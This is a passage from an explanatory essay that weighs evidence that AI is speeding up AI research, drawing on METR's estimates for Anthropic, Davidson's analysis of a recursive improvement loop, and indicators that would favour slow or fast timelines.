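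Part of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside the company can use. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump in early 2026 and no other change of pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic had been more guarded. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A separate METR assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the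 July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations therefore hardly disagree about the speed, although Anthropic's public statement made the small difference in the estimate look fundamental.

Individual researchers report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. Even if every answer was accurate, the company wouldn't move 12 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, estimated how much research speeds up when coding gets faster, though not all of his colleagues accept his assumptions. If half of a researcher's time goes to necessary work that AI can't help with, then even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output.

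### Whether the loop strengthens

A one-time doubling would bring AGI forward by a few years. A loop in which each improvement speeds up the next would bring it forward much further, and forecasters who expect AGI very soon rely mostly on such a loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) returned to the subject with the kind of evidence he had excluded five years earlier, and split the loop into three stages.

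In the first stage, better AI does more research work. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in the work they could do.

The next stage is turning more research work into faster research overall. Researchers need computation to run experiments, so extra labour may help little without it. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without being held back by a lack of computation, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest version of the objection. But he always found it more plausible that the limit would appear later, and a single doubling can't show that it won't.

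Finally, faster research has to produce better AI. Nicholas Bloom's finding that ideas get harder to find would apply here. Davidson thinks the recent record is mildly encouraging, because some of the speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, for example through reinforcement learning.

Davidson moved strongly towards an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, and moderately towards the view that progress would then accelerate until AI far surpassed people. He still considers that second outcome far from inevitable. His 2021 estimate was meant only as a starting point for someone without any evidence about AI itself, and a few months of such evidence were enough to change his views considerably.

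Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mother Jones reports that most people who worry about such risks think the extreme ones are still a few years away. It also quotes a sceptic who thought the METR assessment "is missing too much" to support firm conclusions. That criticism is fair for now, because the assessment covers one year at one company and outsiders can't check most of it.

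### Observations that would favour each view

Forecasters can agree about what AI can do and still disagree about how soon people will use it or how much richer it will make them. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They also say planners should stop assuming that AGI is a long way off if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. In OpenAI's October figures, agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours, so neither condition seems close to being met there. But if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a horizon of two or three hours would reach a 40-hour working week in about a year and a half.

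The table sets out what would favour the view that major technologies take decades and what would favour the view that waits are shortening.

| | Decades | Shorter waits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores keep rising, but success on real work levels off and models stay weak at judgement | Models start to design useful experiments, and several companies keep getting faster by measures that outsiders can check |
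| Adoption | The share of firms using AI rises by a few points a year, mostly for assistance with existing jobs | Firms reorganise their work around AI within a few years, and AI revenue keeps multiplying after Anthropic dominates the total |
| Economic effect | Output per hour grows at about its usual rate into the 2030s | Output per hour grows much faster within a few years of the first AGI |

The processes in these rows can move at different speeds. Success in the laboratory could come quickly while firms take decades to reorganise. People who expect slow change would then be right about the economy and wrong about the invention. This is probably the most likely way for both sides to claim they were right. A doubling of research speed at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that hospitals will change any sooner.

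Productivity statistics will take longer than any other evidence to show how much AI changes the economy. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but output per hour did not accelerate until after 1919. An equal delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would last until 2058. Disappointing productivity figures in 2030 would therefore be consistent with AI eventually changing the economy as much as electricity did.

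People who think history can't be used to date advances in AI would look at forecasts instead. METR's staff did not expect a substantial acceleration, and thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If METR's estimate is right, well-informed people misjudged the pace of their own field less than a year ahead. A sudden stop would support this view equally well, for instance if AI kept improving at checkable tasks for ten years but never learned to choose a good research question. A series of narrow forecasts that came true would be evidence against it, if the forecasters had committed to them in advance and had covered failures as well as successes.
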